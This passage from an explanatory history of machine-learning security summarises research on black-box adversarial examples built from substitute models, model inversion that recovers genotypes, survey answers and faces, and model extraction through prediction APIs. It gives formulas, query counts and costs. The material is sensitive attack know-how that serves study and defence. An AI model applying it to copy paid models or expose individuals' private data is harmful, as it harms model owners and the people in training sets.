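J(x) gives the rate at which the substitute's score for the remote model's label changes with each pixel of x, and sgn keeps only the sign of each rate. With λ = 0.1, every pixel that affects the score moves by a tenth of the range from black to white. This produces inputs along the directions in which the substitute's answer changes, where more labels are most useful. (Papernot and colleagues also tried querying random noise, but substitutes trained on it learned nothing usable.) The attacker sends the new images for labeling, adds them to the old ones and retrains the substitute. The set doubles each time, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

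To make the adversarial examples, the attacker takes an ordinary image x with the correct label y and computes

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇c(x, y))

Here c(x, y) is the substitute's error on the image, and ∇c is how fast that error changes with each pixel. The attack shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. In the main experiments ε was 0.3, a visible change that leaves the digits readable.

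The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks (models made of many layers of simple computing units). Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images of digits, and 36 hours later the service had trained a model with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. They had no access to the model's design or parameters, and it returned only labels. The substitute that began with the 150 test images reached an accuracy of 81.20%, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. With the trackpad digits, the substitute's accuracy was 67.00% and the misclassification rate 78.72%. A substitute could therefore be much less accurate than the original and still produce effective adversarial examples, provided its boundaries ran roughly parallel to the original's.

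Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on models that Amazon and Google had trained on the same digits. Amazon returned probabilities, which they discarded so that the attack used only labels. They tried two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each remote model misclassified.

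| Label queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, refined method | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

In later rounds, the refined method generates new images from only a random selection of the old ones, which stops the set from doubling. It also reverses the direction of the step from time to time. The 800 queries that produced the 96.19% figure would have cost eight cents at Amazon's price.

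The high rate against Amazon's model is not surprising, because it was a logistic regression, a type that Papernot and colleagues consider too simple to resist adversarial examples. They never found out what type of model Google had trained, but the attack still worked. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same rates for 800 queries and also shows that adversarial examples transfer between models trained with different techniques. An attacker can therefore choose a substitute without knowing the target's type.

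Amazon's model misclassified about 8% of the test images even before they were altered. Handwritten digits are also an easy subject, with only 784 grey pixels per image and ten classes. Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign model they had trained themselves, starting from 500 or 1,000 images instead of 100 or 150. With ε at 0.3, the model misclassified between 64% and 69% of the adversarial examples, a lower rate than MetaMind's. With smaller values of ε, however, the attack worked better on traffic signs than on digits. Papernot and colleagues think this is probably because each traffic-sign image has 3,072 input values instead of 784, so the same ε adds almost four times as much change in total.

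Papernot and colleagues say their attack targets the model's "output integrity". They count any misclassified digit as a success, which is broader than the Berkeley group's definition of an integrity violation as a harmful input accepted as harmless. They used query access to make the model give wrong answers, while Tramèr and colleagues used the same kind of access, sometimes on the same service, to copy the model. A provider watching the queries might not be able to tell which attack was under way, since both begin by collecting answers to chosen inputs.

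### Why "black-box" was too coarse

The contrast between white-box and black-box suggests a ranking, in which the attacker who knows more is more dangerous. One of the defences that Papernot and colleagues tested upset this order. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. After training with changes of 0.15 per pixel, a digit model misclassified only 10.12% of examples that the attacker had computed from its own parameters with changes of 0.3. It misclassified 38.54% of those computed from a substitute. The defence had made the model's parameters a poor guide to its weak points, while the substitute, which had not undergone the same training, still pointed to them. A white-box attacker could of course train a substitute too, so the extra knowledge does him no harm. But a defender who tested only against the supposedly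 stronger attack would have thought the model safer than it was. (When the defence used changes of 0.3, both attacks mostly failed.)

"Black-box" also had more than one meaning. Papernot and colleagues used it for an attacker who knows neither the model's design nor its training data, while Tramèr and colleagues used it for a model that users cannot download. A customer who trains a model on Amazon has only black-box access in the second sense, but he knows every record in the training set because he uploaded it. He also differs from the typical gray-box attacker in Biggio and Roli's survey, who knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the training data.

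*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out a similar difference between two Google products. Customers trained the Prediction API on their own data, whereas Google trained the Cloud Vision API, which recognises the contents of images, on its own. Both are black boxes to an outsider. But an attacker who could extract training records would expose a customer's patients or borrowers through the Prediction API, and people in Google's image collection through Cloud Vision.

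The Berkeley taxonomy could not record these differences because its influence axis separates attackers who alter training from those who do not. An attacker who only sends queries counts as exploratory, whether the service returns one label a day or a million confidence values. The interface had begun to appear in classifications by 2017, when *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* included a separate heading for "Model Extraction using Online APIs".

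Papernot and colleagues compare their attack with others by the access each one needs to the interface. A method by Xu and colleagues for disguising malware makes many random changes to a file and uses the classifier's probabilities to choose the most promising versions. It took six days of heavy querying to produce 500 files that evaded detection. If a provider stopped returning confidence values, this method would no longer work as designed. Copying a model with Tramèr and colleagues' method would take many more queries, while Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack would be unaffected. The service would be a black box both before and after the change.

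## Model inversion, 2014 and 2015

Two years before Papernot and Tramèr's groups published their attacks, a group mostly from the University of Wisconsin–Madison showed that a model could help an attacker learn a fact about a person. Their paper, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), named this attack model inversion. A medical model normally takes facts about a patient and predicts an outcome. The attacker already knows the outcome and some of the facts, and uses the model to work out a missing one.

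### A genotype from a dose

The case study was warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little may fail to prevent a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of clinic visits. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in dose. By early 2013 researchers had published more than 50 papers on ways to predict the dose from a patient's genes and background.

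Such studies often publish the finished model but keep the patients' records private. Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know whether the model alone could reveal a patient's genotype, meaning which variants of a gene the patient carries. They used de-identified records that an international consortium had collected at 21 sites in nine countries. These records were already public, so the group could treat them as private and still check every guess. They trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients and held back 853 others.

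The attacker can query the model, and he knows the patient's stable dose, the one that doctors eventually settled on. He also knows either some basic facts, such as age, race, height and weight, or everything in the record except the genotypes. Finally, he knows how common each value of each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be, because studies often publish both. He tries each possible genotype in turn, asks the model what dose it predicts, and compares the prediction with the real dose:

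score(g) = P(g) · P(y | f(g, k))

Here g is a candidate genotype, P(g) is its frequency, k is the set of known facts, f(g, k) is the predicted dose, and y is the real dose. The second factor is the probability that the real dose is y when the model predicts f(g, k). For a linear regression, the attacker can get this probability from a bell curve centred on the prediction. The attacker chooses the genotype with the highest score. If other attributes are also missing, the attacker computes a score for every combination of values and adds up the scores for each genotype.

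Suppose that a gene has three genotypes with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a patient of a certain age, height and weight, the model predicts 35, 28 and 20 mg a week respectively. The patient actually takes 27 mg, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 7 mg. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Genotype | Prior | Predicted dose | Likelihood, exp(−(27 − dose)²/98) | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
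|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.5 | 35 | 0.520 | 0.260 | 0.38 |
| A/G | 0.3 | 28 | 0.990 | 0.297 | 0.44 |
| A/A | 0.2 | 20 | 0.607 | 0.121 | 0.18 |

The model changes the attacker's guess from G/G to A/G, although the new guess is still more likely to be wrong than right. The attack works only to the extent that the genotype changes the prediction. If the model predicted 28 mg in all three cases, the likelihoods would be equal and the attacker would have to guess from the frequencies alone.

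Fredrikson and colleagues prove that no other rule makes fewer errors on average, given what the attacker knows. The proof assumes the attributes are independent, because the attacker knows only their separate frequencies. But the frequency of a genotype varies with ancestry, so an attacker with better background statistics could improve on the rule.

For VKORC1, always guessing the most common genotype was right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to about 58% of the time, 22 percentage points better. A model that the group trained on the records to predict this genotype was only about 5 points better than the attack, so the attack achieved most of the improvement over guessing that a linear model could achieve with full access to the data. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common genotype was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the model trained to predict the genotype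 did better.

The group also ran the attack on the 853 patients whose records were not used in training. The attack was 3 points less accurate on VKORC1 and 1.5 points less accurate on CYP2C9 than it was for training patients. When the group repeated the experiment with 100 different splits of the data, training patients were still easier to attack on average. The gap is small, but much of the later argument about model inversion depends on it.

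### The clinical cost of differential privacy

Researchers had often proposed differential privacy for medical data, and Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether it would stop the attack, even though it does not guarantee that a patient's attributes stay hidden. They tried one method that adds noise to the objective that the regression minimises. Another adds noise to a table of how many patients share each combination of attributes, then uses the table to generate an artificial data set that anyone can train a model on.

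Against the noisy regression with ε of at most 1, the attack no longer did better on training patients than on others, and at ε = 1 it beat the VKORC1 baseline by only 5 points. At ε = 20 there was almost no protection. An attacker could learn more from the artificial data sets, inferring VKORC1 with up to about 63% accuracy, and training patients were more exposed than others at every ε the group tried.

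The group then studied how the noise would affect patients, a question rarely addressed in work on differential privacy. They simulated a clinical trial with patients drawn from the 853. One arm started on the standard 10 mg a day, another on a dose based on the ordinary model, and a third on a dose based on a private model. A physiological model computed how each patient's blood responded over 90 days, with the dose adjusted at simulated clinic visits. The group used the resulting clotting levels to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

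For ε up to 5, the private regression raised all of these risks compared with the fixed dose, and the largest increase in the trial was a factor of 1.26. The private methods helped patients only at ε of 20 or more. A clinic that wanted the stronger privacy settings would therefore have done better to give everyone the same starting dose, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes. These outcomes were simulated, and when the paper appeared, randomised trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improved warfarin dosing.

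In the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, Fredrikson described the ideal as "no increase in the likelihood of adverse health outcomes" with much less chance of guessing a genotype. Better methods of adding noise might not achieve this. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) used the same patients' data to compare the privacy budget, the model's accuracy, the simulated health outcomes and the success of inversion. A method that preserves more accuracy at the same ε is good for patients, but it also preserves the relation between genotype and dose, which both the doctor and the attacker need.

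### Survey answers on BigML

The warfarin attack needed only query access to a model, which prediction services were selling by 2015. That year, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried the same approach on two decision trees that users had published in BigML's gallery. One was trained on a survey by the news site FiveThirtyEight about how Americans like their steak, which also asked, "Have you ever cheated on your significant other?" The other was trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, which asked about watching pornographic films in the past year. The attacker knows a respondent's other answers and tries to use the tree to infer the sensitive one.

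The black-box attack changed little from 2014. The attacker tries both "yes" and "no", then weighs the two predictions using BigML's published figures for how often the tree makes each kind of mistake. Because there are so few unknowns, the attacker needs only four queries for the first tree and two for the second.

A tree downloaded from BigML also recorded how many training respondents had followed each path, and the white-box attack uses these counts. If a respondent's known answers fit two paths, one through "cheated: yes" with 18 people and one through "cheated: no" with 2, the attacker would guess "yes", even though most people in the survey said "no".

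| | FiveThirtyEight: accuracy | Precision | Recall | General Social Survey: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4% | 100% | 21.1% | 80.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Black-box attack | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Always guess "no" | 82.9% | 0% | 0% | 82.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree trained to predict the answer | 99.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 2.3% |

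Precision is the share of the attacker's "yes" guesses that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" answers that the attacker finds. The FiveThirtyEight experiment covered 332 people, of whom about 57 had admitted to cheating. Both attacks found 12 of them. The black-box attack also wrongly flagged two other people, while the white-box attack made no such errors. A short list with no errors would be more useful to a blackmailer, for example, than a small gain in overall accuracy.

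On the General Social Survey, the white-box attack identified fewer than 1% of the people who had watched such films, and about 60% of the black-box attack's "yes" guesses were wrong. The white-box attack never wrongly guessed "yes", so it should have been at least as accurate as always guessing "no", but the table lists its accuracy as 80.3%, against 82.0% for always guessing "no". Perhaps the attack sometimes returned no answer, or the rows describe different sets of people, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

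To see how much depended on being in the training data, the group trained 100 trees on random halves of each data set and attacked both halves. Being in the training half raised the attacker's precision by as much as 70% and his recall by as much as 20%. (The paper's summary puts the average gain in precision on FiveThirtyEight at 593 times. Taken literally, that implies a precision below 0.2% for people outside the training data, when random guessing would score about 17%, so 593% is probably what was meant.)

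A likely reason is that the FiveThirtyEight tree had come close to memorising its respondents. The last row of the table suggests this, since hardly anyone could predict infidelity with 99.8% accuracy from steak preferences and a few demographic facts. A tree can do so for the people in its training data if each path covers few enough of them. Fredrikson and colleagues mention a tree with about 200 paths, which for 332 respondents would average fewer than two per path.

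### Faces from confidence values

Trying every value is impossible when the unknown is a photograph. The images that Fredrikson and colleagues used had about 10,300 pixels, each with its own brightness between 0 and 1. In this attack, the attacker knows only the name of someone whom a face recognition model can identify, and he wants a picture of that person. He looks for an image x that minimises

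c(x) = 1 − f_name(x)

where f_name(x) is the confidence with which the model assigns the image to that name. He starts from a black image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the confidence fastest:

x ← x − λ · ∇c(x)

with λ = 0.1 and at most 5,000 steps. Papernot and colleagues would later use the same kind of calculation to push an image away from its correct class. Here the attacker climbs towards a class, starting from nothing. A second version of the attack adds a term to c(x) for what the attacker already knows, such as a blurred photograph that he wants to sharpen.

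The group trained three models on a public collection of black-and-white photographs of 40 people, using seven of the ten photographs of each person. The first was a softmax regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each person and turns the sums into probabilities. The second was a neural network with one hidden layer, and the third was a deeper network that first compresses the image.

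| Model | Recognition error | Time per face (white-box) | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
| One hidden layer | 4.2% | about 21 minutes | 3,096 |
| Deeper network | 3.3% | about 12 minutes | 4,729 |

In this small test, the softmax model was the least accurate recogniser and exposed people the most, because it gave the sharpest faces. The second model gave faint outlines, and the third gave blurs even after extra steps to remove noise.

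To judge the likeness, the group hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a reconstructed face and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The target was among the five in 80% of the trials. For the softmax model, workers were right 75% of the time overall and picked out the target in up to 87% of the trials that included them. Random guessing among the six answers would succeed about 17% of the time. Workers did worse with the other two models, but still at least twice as well as chance.

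The paper also reports almost 95% for "skilled" workers, but it defines these as workers who had done at least five of the tasks with at least 75% accuracy, so they were selected partly for the result. The test also resembles a police line-up, since workers had candidate photographs to compare. An attacker without such photographs would find a faint outline much less useful.

All this assumed white-box access, which lets the attacker calculate ∇c directly. With black-box access, the attacker can estimate it by changing each pixel slightly and measuring the change in confidence, which takes about two queries per pixel, or 20,600 per step. For the softmax model, the resulting faces looked identical to the white-box ones. For the two networks, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated 50 to 80 days per face. At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries for one softmax face would have cost about $12, and those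 for a face from the network with one hidden layer about $6,400. An attacker could avoid most of this time and expense by copying the model first and inverting the copy, as Tramèr and colleagues later did.

Rounding the confidence values defeated the black-box attack. The attacker changes a pixel slightly and checks whether the confidence rises, for example from 0.312 to 0.313. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.05, he sees 0.3 both times and cannot tell whether the change helped. The group tried rounding to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, and at 0.05 the face was no longer recognisable. At 0.1 the attack produced no image. Many customers would hardly notice such rounding. It does not stop an attacker who has the model's parameters, and the group did not test whether a black-box attacker could adapt, for example by changing many pixels at once.

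One experiment with decision trees varied how early the tree splits on the sensitive feature. When the FiveThirtyEight tree split on it first, the tree's predictions were most accurate, and the attack was only 1% more accurate than the baseline. The attack was more accurate when the split came somewhere in the middle.

### Inference or leak?

Both papers describe what the attacker learns as information leaked by the model. Frank McSherry, who had helped develop differential privacy, answered in a blog post on 14 June 2016, "Statistical inference considered harmful". Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang (2022) list the post in *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography* as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. He and other critics objected that an attacker can learn from a model a correlation that holds across the population, then apply it to people who were never in the training set.

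In the warfarin study, an attacker who knows a patient's dose and background can use the model to guess his VKORC1 genotype with about 55% accuracy, even if he refused to give the consortium his data. The accuracy is 58% if he took part and 36% without the model. About 19 of the 22 points that the model adds therefore come from the link between the gene and the dose, which doctors had already described in print. Protecting the patient's own record could not prevent that part, because the model was trained only on other people's records. Preventing it would mean not publishing how the gene affects the dose, and publishing that was the purpose of the research.

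Differential privacy reflects this view. Some specialists in the field defended the view in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a 2021 reply to a working paper about privacy protection in the US census.

Defenders of the attack can point out that it worked three points better on training patients than on others, a difference that the correlation in the population cannot explain. Their case is much stronger for the decision trees, where the attacker's perfect precision applied only to people in the training data. It is fair to call this a "leak", because someone who had skipped the FiveThirtyEight survey would have been far safer.

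Fredrikson and colleagues also argued that a patient whose employer learns his genotype is no better off because the employer inferred it from other people's data. They measured the risk to the patient from all sources and concluded that where privacy and usefulness are fundamentally at odds, restricting access to the model may be the best option. Their position is coherent, but it requires a different remedy. Adding noise during training can remove the effect of one person's record, but only secrecy or a less informative model can keep an attacker from learning a correlation.

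The disagreement also reveals a gap in the taxonomy. Huang and colleagues' definition of a privacy violation refers to the "system's users", and a patient who never joined the study or used the model is not obviously one of them, although the model helps to expose him. Neither inversion paper cites that definition. The 2015 paper mentions the Berkeley group's 2006 taxonomy and Lowd and Meek's attack, but only as work on evading or disrupting detectors, which it contrasts with its own focus on privacy.

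The objection about outsiders does not apply to the faces, because a person can be a class in a recognition model only if someone has put photographs of him into the training set. But the attacker recovers an image that the model classes as typical, something like an average of the class's members. In the 2015 experiment every class consisted of one person's photographs, so the average looked like that person. The same attack on a class called "dog" would give a generic dog. The workers matched the reconstructions to other pictures of the same people, which is evidence of a likeness but does not show that the attacker had recovered a training photograph.

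A likeness may be enough to identify someone who wants to stay unrecognised. Differential privacy for single photographs would protect him less than it seems to, because the training set holds seven photographs of him and the guarantee weakens with each one.

Researchers soon tried to replace the argument with definitions. Wu and colleagues proposed one in 2016 in the form of a game between an attacker and a model, as *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training* (2020) recounts. Their method covers both black-box and white-box attacks and is not tied to one type of model, though it makes some assumptions about the model and its features. By 2018 researchers had also separated the two effects at issue in the warfarin case. They defined an attacker's advantage in attribute inference as

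Adv = P(correct guess | record from the training set) − P(correct guess | new record from the same population)

For VKORC1 this is about 0.03. An attack that guessed everyone's genotype correctly, both inside and outside the training set, would score zero. The definition therefore measures only the part of a patient's exposure that the critics considered a leak.

Later attacks on faces improved on the blurry images of 2015 by narrowing the search. Generative inversion, developed around 2019 and 2020, uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce realistic images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The attacker typically trains the pair on public photographs of faces, then searches the inputs z of the image-producing network G for the one that maximises f_name(G(z)), so every candidate is a plausible face. According to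 *Reducing Risk of Model Inversion Using Privacy-Guided Training*, a 2019 attack of this kind worked with only black-box access against convolutional neural networks, the deep models then standard for images.

Sharper pictures make it harder to tell how much the attacked model contributed. The generating network can produce realistic eyes and skin for anybody, so a realistic face is no longer evidence that the attack worked, and the experimenter has to show that the face is the target's. Line-ups judged by people, like those of 2015, can do this, but they cost more than checking with a second recognition model. However, adversarial examples often transfer between models, so both models might classify a reconstruction as the target even if it doesn't look much like the person.

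## Model extraction, 2016

Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that reconstructing one face from a neural network would take 50 to 80 days through a prediction API, but it took minutes with the model's parameters. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could often use the API itself to get the parameters, or a close substitute for them. They called this model extraction, and it took a few dozen queries for the simplest models.

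### What counts as a copy

The attacker can query a model f and wants to build a second model, f̂, that gives the same answers, using as few queries as possible. He doesn't know the parameters of f or anything about its training data beyond the statistics that the service publishes. Tramèr and colleagues mostly have him build a copy of the same type as the original, assuming he knows or can guess the type.

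They measure the copy in two ways. Test error is the share of realistic inputs on which the two models disagree:

R_test = (1/|D|) · Σ d(f(x), f̂(x))

The sum runs over a test set D that resembles the training data, and d is 0 if the models give x the same label and 1 if they don't. Uniform error is the same average over typically 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from everything the model accepts. For a loan model, those would include impossible applicants, such as 19-year-olds with 40 years of employment. An attacker who only wants free predictions about real applicants can ignore errors on such inputs, but one looking for fraud that a detector misses might not be able to.

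Both measures compare the copy's outputs with the original's, not with the correct answers. An exact copy therefore has an error of zero even though it repeats all of the original's mistakes, and correcting any of them would raise its error.

Tramèr and colleagues give three motives for extraction. The first is to avoid fees. A customer who pays for each prediction could copy the model and stop paying. So could a customer who trained the model on a service that doesn't allow downloads, which would hurt a provider that relies on prediction fees to recover the cost of training. In the other two, extraction is a step toward another attack. The second motive is to learn about the training data, since attacks such as model inversion work better with the parameters. The third is evasion, the purpose Lowd and Meek had in mind. A spammer with a copy of the filter can test his messages in private.

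### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression with d features has d weights and a constant called the bias, written β. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β))

This conversion can be undone. If the model returns a probability p, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β

The attacker chose the features and received p, so each query gives one linear equation in which only the weights and the bias are unknown. There are d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs d + 1 independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others, to find the only solution. With fewer equations, infinitely many solutions fit the answers. The simplest method is to set every feature to zero, which reveals the bias, and then set one feature at a time to 1. Random inputs almost always work too.

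Here is the calculation for an invented model with two features:

| Query | Confidence p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

If the service rounded its answers to one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and would calculate a bias of about 0.41 and weights of about 1.79 and −0.81. These values are noticeably wrong, but if both features range from −1 to 1, the copy would still give the same label as the original on about 98.5% of inputs.

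In tests on softmax regressions, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places made no difference to extraction. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used labels alone. Rounding had worked much better against black-box inversion of faces, which depends on tiny differences between scores, whereas extraction compares inputs that are far apart.

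"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" tests an attack that copies a logistic regression model with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features. The attack was run on models trained on several public data sets with two classes. Every copy agreed with its original on all tested inputs, and the probabilities differed by less than one billionth. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so a model trained on ten million loans takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a thousand, if both use the same features. The attacker can also choose all the queries in advance and send them as a batch.

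With more than two classes, or with a neural network, the equations have no such tidy solution. The attacker instead searches for parameters whose predictions match the answers he has received. This is what training software already does with labeled data, so he can adapt existing programs. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on models that predicted a person's race from other personal data. For a softmax regression with 530 parameters, 530 queries gave full agreement, and half as many gave 99.96% on test inputs. The neural network had a single hidden layer of 20 nodes and 2,225 parameters:

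| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

For neural networks, the search can end at parameters that fit the answers well but are not the best fit. More queries improved the copies, and with 54,100 on average, they agreed with their originals on every tested input. Even then, the attacker may not have the original's parameters, because different sets can produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden nodes along with all their weights does not change the output.

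Extraction was less efficient when the group guessed the wrong type of model. When they copied the 530-parameter softmax regression with a neural network of 111,005 parameters, ten times as many queries gave only 99.5% agreement.

### Following a tree's paths

Each path through a decision tree ends at a leaf, and the confidence value depends on the training examples that ended up there. Every input that reaches the leaf gets the same value, so the value doesn't vary smoothly with the input and there are no useful equations to solve. But a confidence value with five decimals can identify the leaf. Two applicants who both receive "will repay, 0.87312" probably followed the same path.

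Suppose this is the answer for a tenant who earns $50,000. The attacker changes the income to $0 and then to $100,000, and gets a different confidence value each time. He repeatedly halves the ranges between these incomes and finds that the value changes at $40,000 and $60,000. He then replaces "tenant" with "homeowner" and gets another value. He now knows that the leaf covers tenants who earn between $40,000 and $60,000. Each input that returned a new value reaches a different leaf, which he explores in the same way until he finds no new leaves.

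The method cannot tell leaves apart when they return the same answer. One tree that predicted how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers, and the copy matched it on 86.40% of uniformly random inputs. When queries could leave features blank, the copy matched the original on every tested input. Rounding hurt this method more than equation solving, because it makes more leaves return the same answer. Four of the six trees that predicted classes became much harder to copy when rounding left three or four decimals. Trees that predict a number were unaffected, because their predictions differ from leaf to leaf.

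### Results on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues list four attacks on commercial services, each of which produced a copy that agreed with the original on all tested inputs:

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Personal data and income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
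| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. The group had trained the target models in its own accounts, and it told the affected services about the results in February 2016. The steak figure may not come from an online attack, because it also appears among tests that the group ran on its own computer with a tree downloaded from BigML's gallery, and the description of the online attack on BigML covers only the credit tree.

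Amazon did not document several things an attacker needed to know, such as how the service handled missing values. Tramèr and colleagues guessed, built a copy of the model for each guess, and kept the one that matched the service's answers. They could reuse those answers for every guess, so wrong guesses required no further queries.

These models were small. The credit tree had 26 leaves, and the digit images had 64 pixels each. The experiments show that the interfaces returned enough information to copy such models exactly, but not how well the attacks would have worked on a large commercial model.

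### When the service returns only labels

Tramèr and colleagues expected that a service could stop most of their attacks by withholding its confidence values, so they looked for others that needed only labels. For logistic regressions with two classes, they could use Lowd and Meek's search for the decision boundary. They also tried a more general method, in which the attacker labels some random inputs through the API and trains a copy of the model on them. The attacker then repeatedly queries the inputs the copy is least certain about, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the copy.

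| Type of model | Queries with confidence values | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (full agreement) | 827 (over 99%), or 2,050 with Lowd and Meek's method |
| Logistic regression, more classes | 260 (full agreement) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

All the figures are averages. The largest increase was 100-fold, for regressions with more than two classes. At Amazon's price, those 26,000 queries would have cost $2.60, and the 108,200 queries for a neural network about $11. Withholding confidence values slowed the attacker without making the attack expensive. For neural networks, choosing queries near the boundary worked barely better than choosing them at random, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying would always be cheaper than paying for predictions. They did not test label-only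 attacks on trees.

Differential privacy, the standard protection for training data, would not have prevented extraction either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless learning algorithm that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The algorithm is differentially private because no record can affect the result, yet an attacker can recover the weights with d + 1 queries. They suggest that a similar guarantee for the model's parameters might help, but leave open how it would work.

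### Forty faces from one copy

Tramèr and colleagues returned to the softmax model from the 2015 face experiment to show that extraction could expose people as well as models. The model had 412,160 weights, one for each pixel for each person. They sent it 41,216 queries and spent ten hours fitting a copy to the outputs. White-box inversion of the copy then produced all 40 faces, which looked the same as those made from the original.

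Inverting the model directly through the API would have taken about 20 times as many queries as copying it first, based on the group's count of 20,600 queries per face. That count is probably too low, because in 2015 it took 20,600 queries to make a single step towards a face, and the softmax faces took 5.6 steps on average. On those figures, direct inversion would have taken more than 100 times as many queries. The group estimated that inverting the copy took about 11 hours for all 40 people, including the time to extract it, instead of 16. An attacker who wanted only one face might have been quicker without the copy.

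Extracting a kernel logistic regression model also exposed its training data, because such a model classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples, and the attacker solves for those examples as part of the extraction. From a model built around 20 handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable individual digits. When the model stored 1,257 digits and they solved for only ten, the results looked like the average digit of each class. No cloud service offered this type of model at the time.

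### BigML's reply

*Wired* covered the research under the headline "How to Steal an AI". BigML responded with a blog post by atakancetinsoy, *Hype or Reality?*, which denies that the work exposed any threat to its platform. BigML's users could already download their own models and make predictions with them for free, so they had no reason to steal them. Copying could matter only if a user kept a model secret and sold its predictions, and BigML said that none of its customers was doing this.

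This is a fair correction to the headline. BigML had launched its gallery in 2012 partly so that users could sell predictions from hidden models, but four years later the researchers' own models were apparently the only ones hidden in this way. The small market doesn't make BigML's secrecy any more reliable, though. The reply also deals almost entirely with lost fees and barely addresses the other two motives. The owner of a fraud detector loses something when a fraudster copies it, even if he never meant to charge for it.

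atakancetinsoy also calls many of the results obvious. Anyone who can query a model can use it to label data and train an imitation, just as someone who looks up enough air fares can work out an airline's pricing. That was true, and Lowd and Meek had said something similar in 2005. It was less obvious that a few dozen queries could produce an exact copy, or that the extra digits in a confidence value made so much difference.

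Charging more for each prediction is the weakest of the defences that BigML proposed. A query costs the same as a prediction, so copying a model is cheaper than honest use, at any price, for a customer who needs more predictions than copying takes queries. Copying the credit tree took 1,150 queries. A higher price might persuade the customer to build his own model from scratch, but it would also drive away honest customers.

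BigML had a better case for recommending more complex models, such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that these would resist exact extraction, although they had not tested any. BigML added that it could "easily detect and throttle" the systematic searches needed to copy a complex classifier, and that intellectual property law would discourage copying, as it does for other software. It gave no evidence for either claim. An owner seems unlikely to notice the 41 ordinary-looking queries that can reveal a logistic regression, but a large model might need so many that its owner would notice.

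### Accuracy and fidelity

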